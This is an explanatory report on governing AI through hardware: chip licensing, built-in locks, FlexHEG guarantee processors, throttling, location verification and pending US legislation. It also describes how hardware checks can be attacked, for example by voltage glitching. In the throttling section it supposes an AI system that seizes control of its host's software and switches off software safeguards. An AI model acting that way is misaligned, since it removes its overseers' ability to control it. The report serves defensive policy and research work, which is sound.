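# Regulating AI chips: licences, built-in controls and programmes to replace existing hardware

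## What do these proposals regulate, and why do they start with chips?

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is short for computing power, and the hardware is mostly a few lines of specialised processors, called AI chips, in large data centres. Some proposals would require a licence to own these chips or rent them out. Others would require manufacturers to build controls into every new chip that can reveal its location or shut it down if it lacks permission to run. A smaller group covers chips that companies have already bought. The United States began restricting exports of the fastest chips to China in October 2022. Built-in controls attract interest partly because those restrictions are hard to enforce once a chip has left the country.

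### From chip to data centre

An AI chip multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers very fast, and these operations make up nearly all of a neural network's computation. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and Google designs its own, the TPU. A consumer GPU, the graphics card in a gaming computer, performs the same arithmetic. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguishes AI chips from consumer GPUs by how quickly they can exchange data with other chips. The largest models need hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and gaming cards do that slowly.

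Data-centre chips commonly come eight to a server. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the power draw of one such Nvidia server as 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster is a set of servers connected by fast networking so that they work, in effect, as one computer. Their example is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which works out at 2,500 servers and a little over 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The data centre that houses this equipment is an industrial building that can cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars.

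These machines do two jobs, training and inference. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy may need only a few dozen chips. Training takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, but inference uses more computing power in total because so many copies are running. The difference matters to regulators because a large training run is a single conspicuous event in one place, while anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model somewhere else.

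Floating-point operations (FLOP) are the individual sums that chips perform. A training run is measured by its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If each H100 in the Amazon cluster sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (a round figure assumed for illustration), 20,000 of them would perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 145 days.

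Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio is based on the chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

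### The case for regulating hardware

A government that wanted to control AI development could in principle regulate any of its inputs: data, algorithms, researchers or chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are the easiest to govern because they are physical objects. A chip is in one place at a time, only one person can use its full capacity at once, and whoever holds it can shut others out by unplugging it. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed, which they cannot do with talent. An algorithm, by contrast, is information that anyone can copy for free once it has been published. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

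Regulating chips would achieve little if AI capabilities didn't depend heavily on them. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute used for notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months over the 13 years to 2023, while the computing power a dollar could buy took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so the most capable models came from large, expensive installations that use a lot of power and are hard to hide.

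However, a regulator can see a data centre without knowing what happens inside it. Shavit points out that training a useful model and training a criminal one take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A regulator who can only count chips can limit how many someone has, but not what they do with them. Much of the technical literature tries to solve this problem by having the chips themselves supply evidence about their use.

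### Who makes them

Several steps in the supply chain depend largely on a single company. Factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to etch the finest circuits, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names only one maker, the Dutch company ASML. TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate. It also essentially controls CoWoS, the packaging step that mounts the processor beside its memory.

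That memory is a stacked type called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and three companies supply it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to a market report summarised by SamMobile (2026) (the shares add up to more than 100% because of rounding). Samsung's share was 21% a quarter earlier, so shares move quickly among the same three firms.

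Nvidia dominates AI chip design, though less than people often suppose. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5% of the total for the suppliers it covers. Google came next with 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei were far behind. The older figure of over 90%, which Sastry and colleagues repeat, is for data-centre GPUs and leaves out Google's TPUs.

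Some of these chokepoints are more useful to a regulator than others. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, which also supplies phone and computer processors. Inspectors would therefore find it easier to track AI chips at packaging plants, where they would see almost nothing else, than by counting logic wafers, most of which are for other products.

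Ownership has also become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A licensing authority would therefore oversee a few very large licensees and many smaller ones that hold the other 29%.

A policy that depends on a handful of firms in friendly countries assumes that few other suppliers will emerge, which may not remain true. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to a country gives it a reason to build its own supply chain. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, the Chinese maker CXMT increased its share of the market for ordinary memory (DRAM) from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026. That gain was not in HBM, and making ordinary memory is a long way from making a complete AI chip.

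### Three kinds of rule

The proposals regulate different things, and it helps to keep them apart:

1. Rules on ownership and use say who may buy, hold or rent AI chips. Export controls belong here, along with licences for data centres and identity checks on cloud customers.
2. Rules on design say what a new chip must contain before anyone may sell it, such as a means of proving its location or refusing to run without a valid licence.
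3. Rules on legacy chips say what happens to hardware that predates the design rules. The owner might have to retrofit it, move it to a supervised site or give it up in exchange for a compliant replacement.

Even a good design rule does not replace a legacy rule, because it covers only new chips. Suppose a law required every AI chip sold from January 2028 to contain a module that shuts it down when its licence lapses. The owner of the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier bought every chip years before that date, so none has the module and the law does not apply to them. The cluster could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 145 days. If anything, the law would make those chips more attractive to a buyer who wants to avoid supervision.

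Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips were already on the market, that many lacked the security features his scheme needed, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or even find them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them. Their share of the world's compute may well fall, but whether they could support a dangerous training run depends on the total compute they provide. Shavit also acknowledged that his system could not guarantee detection of violations small enough to be carried out on the untracked chips.

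The stock of chips without adequate controls also grows while engineers develop compliant ones. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that adequately hardened chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop. Meanwhile, Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that rate held for 18 months, the capacity sold each quarter would be four times its present level when the first compliant chip shipped, and every chip sold in the meantime would lack the required controls. This is simple extrapolation, and growth may slow. Still, Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had already sold computing capacity equivalent to roughly 20 million Nvidia H100 chips.

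### How the idea developed

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with one of the first discussions, in 2018, of computing power as a means of influencing AI. Shavit's paper developed the idea into a system of inspections. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, the owner would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips against the records. Supply-chain monitoring would ensure that nobody held undeclared chips. He modelled this on nuclear safeguards, where inspectors have to tell civilian from military use of the same centrifuges.

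Shavit wanted chips to produce evidence, and CNAS wanted them to enforce rules as well. Its design put a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless the firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, the chip held a current operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires. CNAS observed that chips on sale already had much of the necessary technology, but that manufacturers had not generally built it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Later FlexHEG designs would put a tamper-resistant processor beside the chip to check rules that can change.

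A month later Sastry and colleagues published an overview of the field. They described twelve possible mechanisms, from chip registries to remote shutdown, and sorted them by whether they help governments see AI development, steer it or enforce rules on it. The 19 authors did not endorse the twelve and disagreed about which were desirable, but they recommended leaving out consumer-scale hardware as far as possible to protect privacy.

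Attention has stayed uneven since. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found more effort going into controlling chips under supervision than into tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

### What if AI needs fewer chips?

The main objection is that reaching a given capability takes less compute every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware explains part of the drop, but better algorithms alone halved the required compute every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If that trend continues, a compute threshold that covers only giant companies today would miss a mid-sized firm that reaches the same capability a few years later.

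Pilz and colleagues accept the trend but dispute what follows from it. In their model, performance is *p = fₐ(fₕ(i))*, where *fₕ* gives the number of operations an investment *i* buys at current hardware prices, and *fₐ* gives the performance that algorithms get from those operations. When either function improves, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, which they call the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance, and this performance effect benefits the biggest spender too. Smaller firms therefore reach the level the biggest spender used to have, but by then the biggest spender has moved to a higher one. As long as new dangers appear first in the most capable models, a regulator is right to watch the largest users of compute.

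There is some evidence that the biggest spenders gain more from algorithmic progress than everyone else. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing individual innovations from small models and adding estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Much of the rest seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with model size. The largest was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer used in today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

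Their Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the claim about large models is an extrapolation. Other work leaves open whether algorithms help equally at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that they do, because there wasn't enough data to test the alternative.

Regulation might also change the pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress so far has favoured large scale, but suggests that a long-term limit on compute might lead researchers to algorithms that get more out of small training runs. Strict chip rules would then encourage research that weakens them. Sastry and colleagues had considered a similar worry and thought the extra push would be modest, since every developer already has a strong incentive to get more from the chips it owns. That seems right as long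 as a company can buy more chips next year, but less obviously so otherwise.

The performance effect is a good answer to worries about what the most advanced model can do next, but a much weaker one to worries about a fixed capability, such as designing a pathogen, which stays just as dangerous after the leaders have moved past it. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that oversight of large investors deals with the worst risks "at least for a time", and that the leaders' better models may not provide a defence in fields such as biology where attack is easier. Some models also need little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the executive order's general threshold.

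How long this lasts depends on the smallest cluster regulators can find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect clusters down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 20,000-chip cluster is well above that limit. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same training run would fall below it, needing 2,000 chips and about 2.5 megawatts for the servers.

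## How could a chip be made to stop working without permission?

A cluster of 2,000 chips may be too small for satellites to find, but it would be of little use to its owner if every chip stopped when its permission ran out. Designs for licensing chips make each chip stop by itself unless it has recently received permission to carry on. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. A remote off switch is a simpler idea, but Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that it would fail against the owners regulators worry about most, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

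### How a chip proves what it is running

Nearly all of these designs rely on digital signatures. A manufacturer or regulator holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message, but cannot use that key to forge a signature. A chip can therefore store the public key safely, even if a hostile owner can read it.

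The owner must not be able to rewrite the circuit that does the checking. A root of trust is a small part of the chip whose code and keys the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. It runs first when the power comes on and checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, the low-level code that operates the chip. If the signature is wrong, the chip does not start. This process is called secure boot. An owner could still try to avoid a new rule by reinstalling older firmware, which also has a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in protected memory, so that the chip can reject anything older.

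Attestation lets someone check the result remotely. The root of trust computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the code changes, and signs it with a private key unique to that chip. The checker compares the hash with that of the approved version. The checker also sends a new random number beforehand, which the chip must include in what it signs, so that the owner can't reuse an earlier report from approved firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were using this kind of evidence to build credible records of how a developer trained a model.

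Attestation does not restrict a chip's use by itself. A chip can accurately report what software it is running and still run anything for anyone, unless somebody acts on the report.

Secure boot also has a well-known weakness to voltage glitching. An attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment the root of trust is checking the signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass.

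### An operating licence, step by step

An operating licence turns these parts into a restriction. Details vary between designs, but a complete scheme would work roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a private key as its identity and enters the matching public key in a register.
2. When its permission is running low, the chip generates a random one-time number, called a nonce, and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the owner.
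3. If the authority approves, it signs a message that contains the nonce and an allowance of computing.
4. The chip checks the signature and the nonce, adds the allowance to a counter, and subtracts from the counter as it works.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until a new licence arrives.

The nonce makes each licence usable only once. Petrie proposes 128-bit numbers. If a million chips each contained 10,000 circuits, and each circuit needed two licences a day, the authority would issue about 3.7 × 10¹³ licences in five years. The chance that a new nonce would match any earlier one would then be about 10⁻²⁵.

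A licensed chip doesn't need a permanent connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that hardware can check a licence offline, and that the owner can renew it when a connection or a physical delivery becomes available. *Resourced Authority* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, using a slow online process to sign licences and a separate, fast local process to meter each use.

A chip running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision, would need an allowance of about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations to run for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). Chips rarely run at peak speed, though. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier for a training run, the same allowance would last 75 days, and an owner could make it last longer by leaving the chip idle. In Petrie's design the counter resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, which limits hoarding but does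 not set a date when permission ends. To make permission lapse on a particular day, a regulator would need a trustworthy clock inside the chip or would have to issue small allowances often. The rule would also have to define an operation, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones.

The size of the allowance matters a great deal for large training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations spread over 20,000 chips takes 5 × 10²¹ operations per chip. An authority that issued two full monthly allowances to each of those chips would therefore have authorised enough computation for the whole run, whatever the owner used it for.

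Control of the chips also depends on who holds the signing key. *Resourced Authority* argues that whoever holds the key that the chip trusts is the governing authority, whatever the statute says. Petrie warns that a thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences, and that someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable every chip. He suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence, using different keys for different batches of chips, and having the authority keep encrypted backups in several countries or regions. The backups partly work against the other precautions, because each one is another copy that could be stolen.

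### Firmware licensing

The quickest design needs no new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a minimal licensing system that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The chip would need secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. He calls these features relatively common and estimates that existing chips with them could support licensing within a year. He also sees a commercial benefit for manufacturers, who might be allowed to sell licensed chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

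A regulator could not do this alone, because secure boot rejects firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. The company that designed the chip, or the maker of another component on the same board, would have to write and sign the update. The three features stop an owner from going back to an older version once the update is installed, but they do not make anyone install it. They are enough for a new chip that leaves the factory with the licensing code already running. For chips that people already own, a regulator would also need a way to get the update installed.

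Petrie and Aarne suggest that the authority could renew a chip's licence only after auditors had received evidence that the owner had kept to an agreement. A simple firmware lock could then enforce fairly complicated promises, as long as a person or program outside the chip could judge the evidence.

Firmware licensing is most vulnerable to physical attack. It depends on a few checks in one place, so a single successful voltage glitch could let the owner load firmware with no licence check. An export-control violator with a handful of chips might manage this in a laboratory. Doing it reliably on 10,000 chips would be much harder, especially as each might need the same treatment after every restart, but a well-funded attacker would still have only one mechanism to defeat.

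### Thousands of locks in one chip

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to avoid giving attackers a single target. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block generates its own nonce, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance. Each also does some small but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right, and stops doing it when the allowance runs out. A chip with even a few dead parts produces faulty results, so an attacker has to defeat the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits mixed in with them.

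The blocks are small. Their largest component checks signatures, and for this Petrie relies on a published circuit of fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that circuit needs fewer than 36,000 transistors, and he allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Having so many blocks makes the chip harder to attack. If a glitch worked on any given block 99.9% of the time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks in one pass would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. Physically rewiring the chip would also be slow. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material on a tiny scale, and Petrie says the features of current AI chips are finer than most such tools can resolve.

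However, the calculation only holds if the failures are independent. The ten thousand blocks are copies of the same circuit, so an attacker who found a flaw in the signature check could use it on all of them. Petrie therefore proposes building several kinds of block into each chip. One kind would use encryption that should resist quantum computers. Another would use no cryptography. The authority and the block would share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would reveal 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. After about 100 licences, an attacker might know half the secret and would have to guess roughly 25 bits to forge the next licence. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations at one guess a second would take about a year.

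A faulty block could also stop a chip that has permission to run. If one block in a million failed by accident, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a broken one and might not work for a paying customer. Petrie replies that chip designers already manage this risk for the many other components they license from outside firms. That is fair, although those components usually can't stop the whole chip.

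Renewing licences could also be awkward for large clusters. After a power cut, a cluster of 20,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 200 million licences before it could restart. An authority that signed 10,000 a second (an assumed rate) would take over five and a half hours, unless a later design allowed one signature to cover many blocks. The data centre would also have to send out 3.2 gigabytes of random numbers, the nonces. Petrie's estimate is far lower, about 10 kilobytes, which would suit a chip with several hundred blocks, but even that amount worries him for data centres deliberately cut off from the internet. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a security guard could not easily tell a licence request from stolen model weights.

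Locking a chip also does not show who has it. In the main version of the design, the chip holds only a public key and no secret identity. An attacker therefore has no secret to extract, but a licensed owner could pass off nonces from a smuggled chip as its own while leaving a registered chip idle. The total authorised computing would stay the same, but some of it would happen in the wrong place. Petrie's design does not cover the decision to authorise, and a real scheme would probably need attestation alongside the locks.

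Petrie reports no prototype or simulation of the blocks. He says only that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the hardware already in use.

### FlexHEG: a second processor that checks the rules

An operating licence controls only whether a chip may run. Petrie and Aarne wanted hardware that could enforce a wider range of promises, including ones nobody has thought of yet. In their FlexHEG report, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, they propose placing a separate guarantee processor beside the AI chip. This processor can check data about the chip's work against a set of rules and block work that breaks them. It accepts new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved them. For example, two governments that signed a treaty might both have to approve any change.

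Under the proposal, the hardware and code would also be open to inspection, because a country is unlikely to install a rival's processor in its data centres if its design is secret. The guarantee processor could also benefit AI developers by confirming that a training run had stayed within the rules without showing an inspector the model.

A secure enclosure surrounds the equipment. If the owner only needs to show what happened in the past, the enclosure can leave evidence of tampering for an inspector to find. Evidence isn't enough to secure a promise about the future, because an owner who had decided to break it would not care about being found out. The enclosure would then have to disable the chip permanently before the attacker could reach the keys or bypass the guarantee processor.

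In the most secure arrangement, called an interlock, data has to pass through the guarantee processor on its way to or from the chip. One proposal is to rebuild the network card for this purpose, because outside companies might be able to do that without redesigning the chip. Controlling the network would powerfully restrict large training runs, even if the chip were unmodified. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the processor would be a single point of failure because it handles everything, and that nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip down.

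FlexHEG's overhead figures are targets. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra 1–2% in cost under normal conditions, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the project. They mention one prototype, which is an external device that measures a chip's power draw, not a processor that can block forbidden work.

The report estimates that adding FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. After a new generation goes on sale, the previous one stays useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a range based on Epoch AI's data. If manufacturers started work in January 2027, chips without FlexHEG would therefore stop being useful for frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between late 2030 and late 2034. The report nevertheless sets a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, which explains why it considers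 parts that could be added to existing equipment.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, consider a different threat, an AI system that has gained control of the software on its host computer and could switch off any safeguard that also runs in software. Shutting down the whole chip would also stop harmless programs that share it, so they looked for a way to reduce speed in stages, using circuits the software cannot reach.

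They concentrated on memory. A chip spends much of its time fetching numbers, and it keeps the ones it needs soon in a fast shared store called the L2 cache. The researchers simulated an Nvidia A100 and varied the size, delay and bandwidth of the cache, along with other parts of the memory system. Which change mattered most depended on the job:

- When a language model reads a prompt, it processes many words at once and reuses the same data repeatedly. Cutting one measure of the cache's capacity to an eighth reduced performance by 80%, because the chip had to keep going back to slower memory.
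- When the model writes its answer, it produces one small piece at a time and has little other work to do while it waits. Increasing the cache's delay eightfold reduced performance by 80%, but the same change hardly affected the reading stage.

An operator could slow one kind of work much more than another. Lowering the clock speed of the chip's internal network slowed reading more, by 87%, but it also slowed everything else, so the researchers left it out of their main proposal. The four controls they kept would add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at the A100's usual clock speed.

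This is the best-tested of the four designs, in that someone has run realistic programs on a detailed model of it. The tests covered running AI models, not training them. If training slowed by the same 80%, the 20,000-chip cluster would do the work of 4,000 chips, and its 145-day run would take about two years. An owner could offset that slowdown by using five times as many chips.

Ma and Forzani also assume away the problem Petrie addresses. In their threat model, an attacker may hold the chip but cannot alter its circuits, and a trusted authority can send a signed command to begin throttling. A smuggled chip kept offline will never receive that command. The two ideas work better together. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that an expired licence could trigger throttling instead of a complete stop, so an honest customer whose renewal arrived late could keep running a data centre at reduced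 speed.

### How close is any of this to a working chip?

| Design | What it restricts | Evidence so far | Overhead | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | The whole chip | Initial design analysis | No new hardware | Within a year on suitable chips |
| Embedded off-switches | The whole chip, through thousands of parts | Design on paper | About 0.5% of chip area, calculated | Years, with no exact estimate |
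| FlexHEG, built in | Work that breaks an updatable rule | Design, plus an external power-measuring prototype | Target of 1–2% of cost | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips |
| Throttling | Speed, by type of work | Simulation of an A100 | Under about 10,000 flip-flops, estimated | A new chip design |

None of the overhead figures comes from a finished chip, and they measure different things. A circuit that takes up very little area can still delay a product by a year if it complicates the layout, and James Petrie acknowledges that the security blocks could complicate it. Petrie wrote or co-wrote three of the four designs, so their agreement about what is feasible is weaker evidence than it appears.

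Ansari, who is outside that group, published a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. It sorts them into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Collecting cloud companies' billing records is deployable now. Metering inside the chip, which an operating licence depends on, "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms, and says these are the ones an international treaty would need most.

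The ratings are Ansari's own judgements, based on published work and on the more cautious view where sources disagreed. They cover technical readiness but not economic cost, so a "near-term" mechanism could still be too expensive to use. They are consistent with Petrie's one-year estimate for firmware, because Ansari rated what exists today and Petrie estimated how long a willing manufacturer would need.

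Some of the metering may exist already. According to Ansari, RAND, an American research organisation, found that the H100 contains counters for operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power. RAND thought manufacturers could adapt these and add a licensed limit. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a determined cheat, because engineers built the counters for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. This approach may be enough for a cloud company that wants to keep its operating permit, but it would not stop a smuggler for long.

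How much protection a chip needs is disputed. Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, where officials accept that a state could break a seal as long as they would find out. This works for chips in declared data centres that inspectors visit, but not for chips that have left the legal market, because nobody will check their seals. The lock on those chips has to withstand tampering for at least as long as the chips are worth using.

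Estimates of the total delay are fairly close. Ansari adds CNAS's estimate of four years for widespread deployment to its development estimate, given earlier, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Petrie and Aarne's range is 3.7 to 7.9 years. Onni Aarne worked on both estimates, so they are not independent, and both assume that the leading chip companies cooperate.

### Foster's plan for a licensing law

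In the spring of 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill to require such a lock. The bill would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips, and would prevent chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. The start-up lock would be significantly harder to engineer than the tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

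The Chip Security Act, described in Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), adopted only the location part. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft avoids suggesting mandatory kill switches, forbids features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves performance throttling for a later feasibility study. The news site Infobae points out that the bill would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. The bill was still pending at the end of November 2026.

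In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. The bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip could connect only after its licence passed a check, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but the remark concerned the location safeguards in the existing bill, not licensing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that the account comes from one lawmaker, that Nvidia put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to a request to confirm it. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would impose a tracking tool on some foreign cloud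 companies. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that this tool verifies the identity and location of chips. It does not control whether they have permission to run.

Published accounts of the interview do not explain what "connect" means, and its meaning could greatly change what the rule prevents. If a chip needs a licence to join the internet, an owner could avoid the rule by keeping a private cluster offline. If it needs one to exchange data with other chips, the rule would stop large training runs, but a single server might still be able to run a small model. Requiring a licence for any calculation would be the strictest version and would need one of the locks described above. The accounts also leave open who would sign the licences and how long each would last.

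The choice between firmware licensing and dedicated hardware would also affect the timetable. If Petrie is right, a law that accepted firmware licensing could apply to suitable new chips about a year after manufacturers began work. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding dedicated hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years. On that estimate, if a law required dedicated hardware and manufacturers began work at the start of 2028, they would finish between 2029 and 2032.

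## How can a chip prove where it is, and who requires it to?

Location verification lets a regulator find out roughly where a chip is without shutting it down. At the start of December 2026, it was the control Congress was closest to requiring.

### Timing a reply

The leading method goes by two names, ping-based and delay-based location verification. It needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place:

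1. The server sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, as it does in attestation, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay in the chip's reply limits how far it can be from the server. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within about 100 × *t* kilometres of the server. For a 10-millisecond round trip, that is about 1,000 km.

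Suppose the server is in Singapore and the buyer claims to keep its chips there. Hainan, China's southernmost large island, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds by fibre. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and the whole Chinese mainland. A cautious regulator might allow for radio links, which carry signals about one and a half times as fast as fibre. The chip could then be up to 1,500 km from the server, which is still not far enough to reach Hainan.

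Real replies are slower than this because cables rarely run straight, routers hold traffic in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If signing took 2 milliseconds, a chip in the same building as the server could appear to be up to 200 km away. These delays all make the chip seem further away than it is. A chip that is where its owner says it is may therefore sometimes fail the check, but a distant chip cannot pass just by rerouting its traffic, because the owner can add delay but not remove it.

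Internet addresses offer no such protection. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava warned that this was not conclusive, because a proxy or virtual private network (VPN) could route traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere. A VPN can change a chip's apparent address, but the detour slows its replies.

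GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours measuring delays, which is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify and still good enough for enforcing export controls.

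The accuracy of the location estimate depends on the number of landmark servers. One server places the chip within a circle, and several narrow its location to the area where their circles overlap. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Apple's Find My function, which overstates its accuracy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to reliably distinguish central Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, about 25 km away, let alone two neighbouring data centres.

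For a regulator worried about China, confusing Singapore with Malaysia may not matter much, but locating chips near China's borders is harder. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the nearest border crossing, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there within 1.4 milliseconds to prove that it was still in Vietnam. Slow signing or one congested router would push the reply past that limit, and an honest owner in Hanoi might then need an inspector to confirm that the chip had not left the country.

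### Silent chips and stolen keys

A chip cannot reply while it is switched off or in a crate. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing gives little information during shipping and storage, before installation. Some data centres also deliberately keep their chips off the internet. In all these cases the regulator gets no reply, which is also what would happen with a smuggled chip.

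If 1% of the chips in the 20,000-chip cluster from earlier sections were out of service on any given day, 200 chips would fail to respond to location checks for innocent reasons. A regulator would have to allow time for repairs, and if it allowed 30 days, a smuggler would have 30 days to move chips before anyone asked about them. After that, investigators could use the missing responses to identify which chips were gone, who last had them and roughly where.

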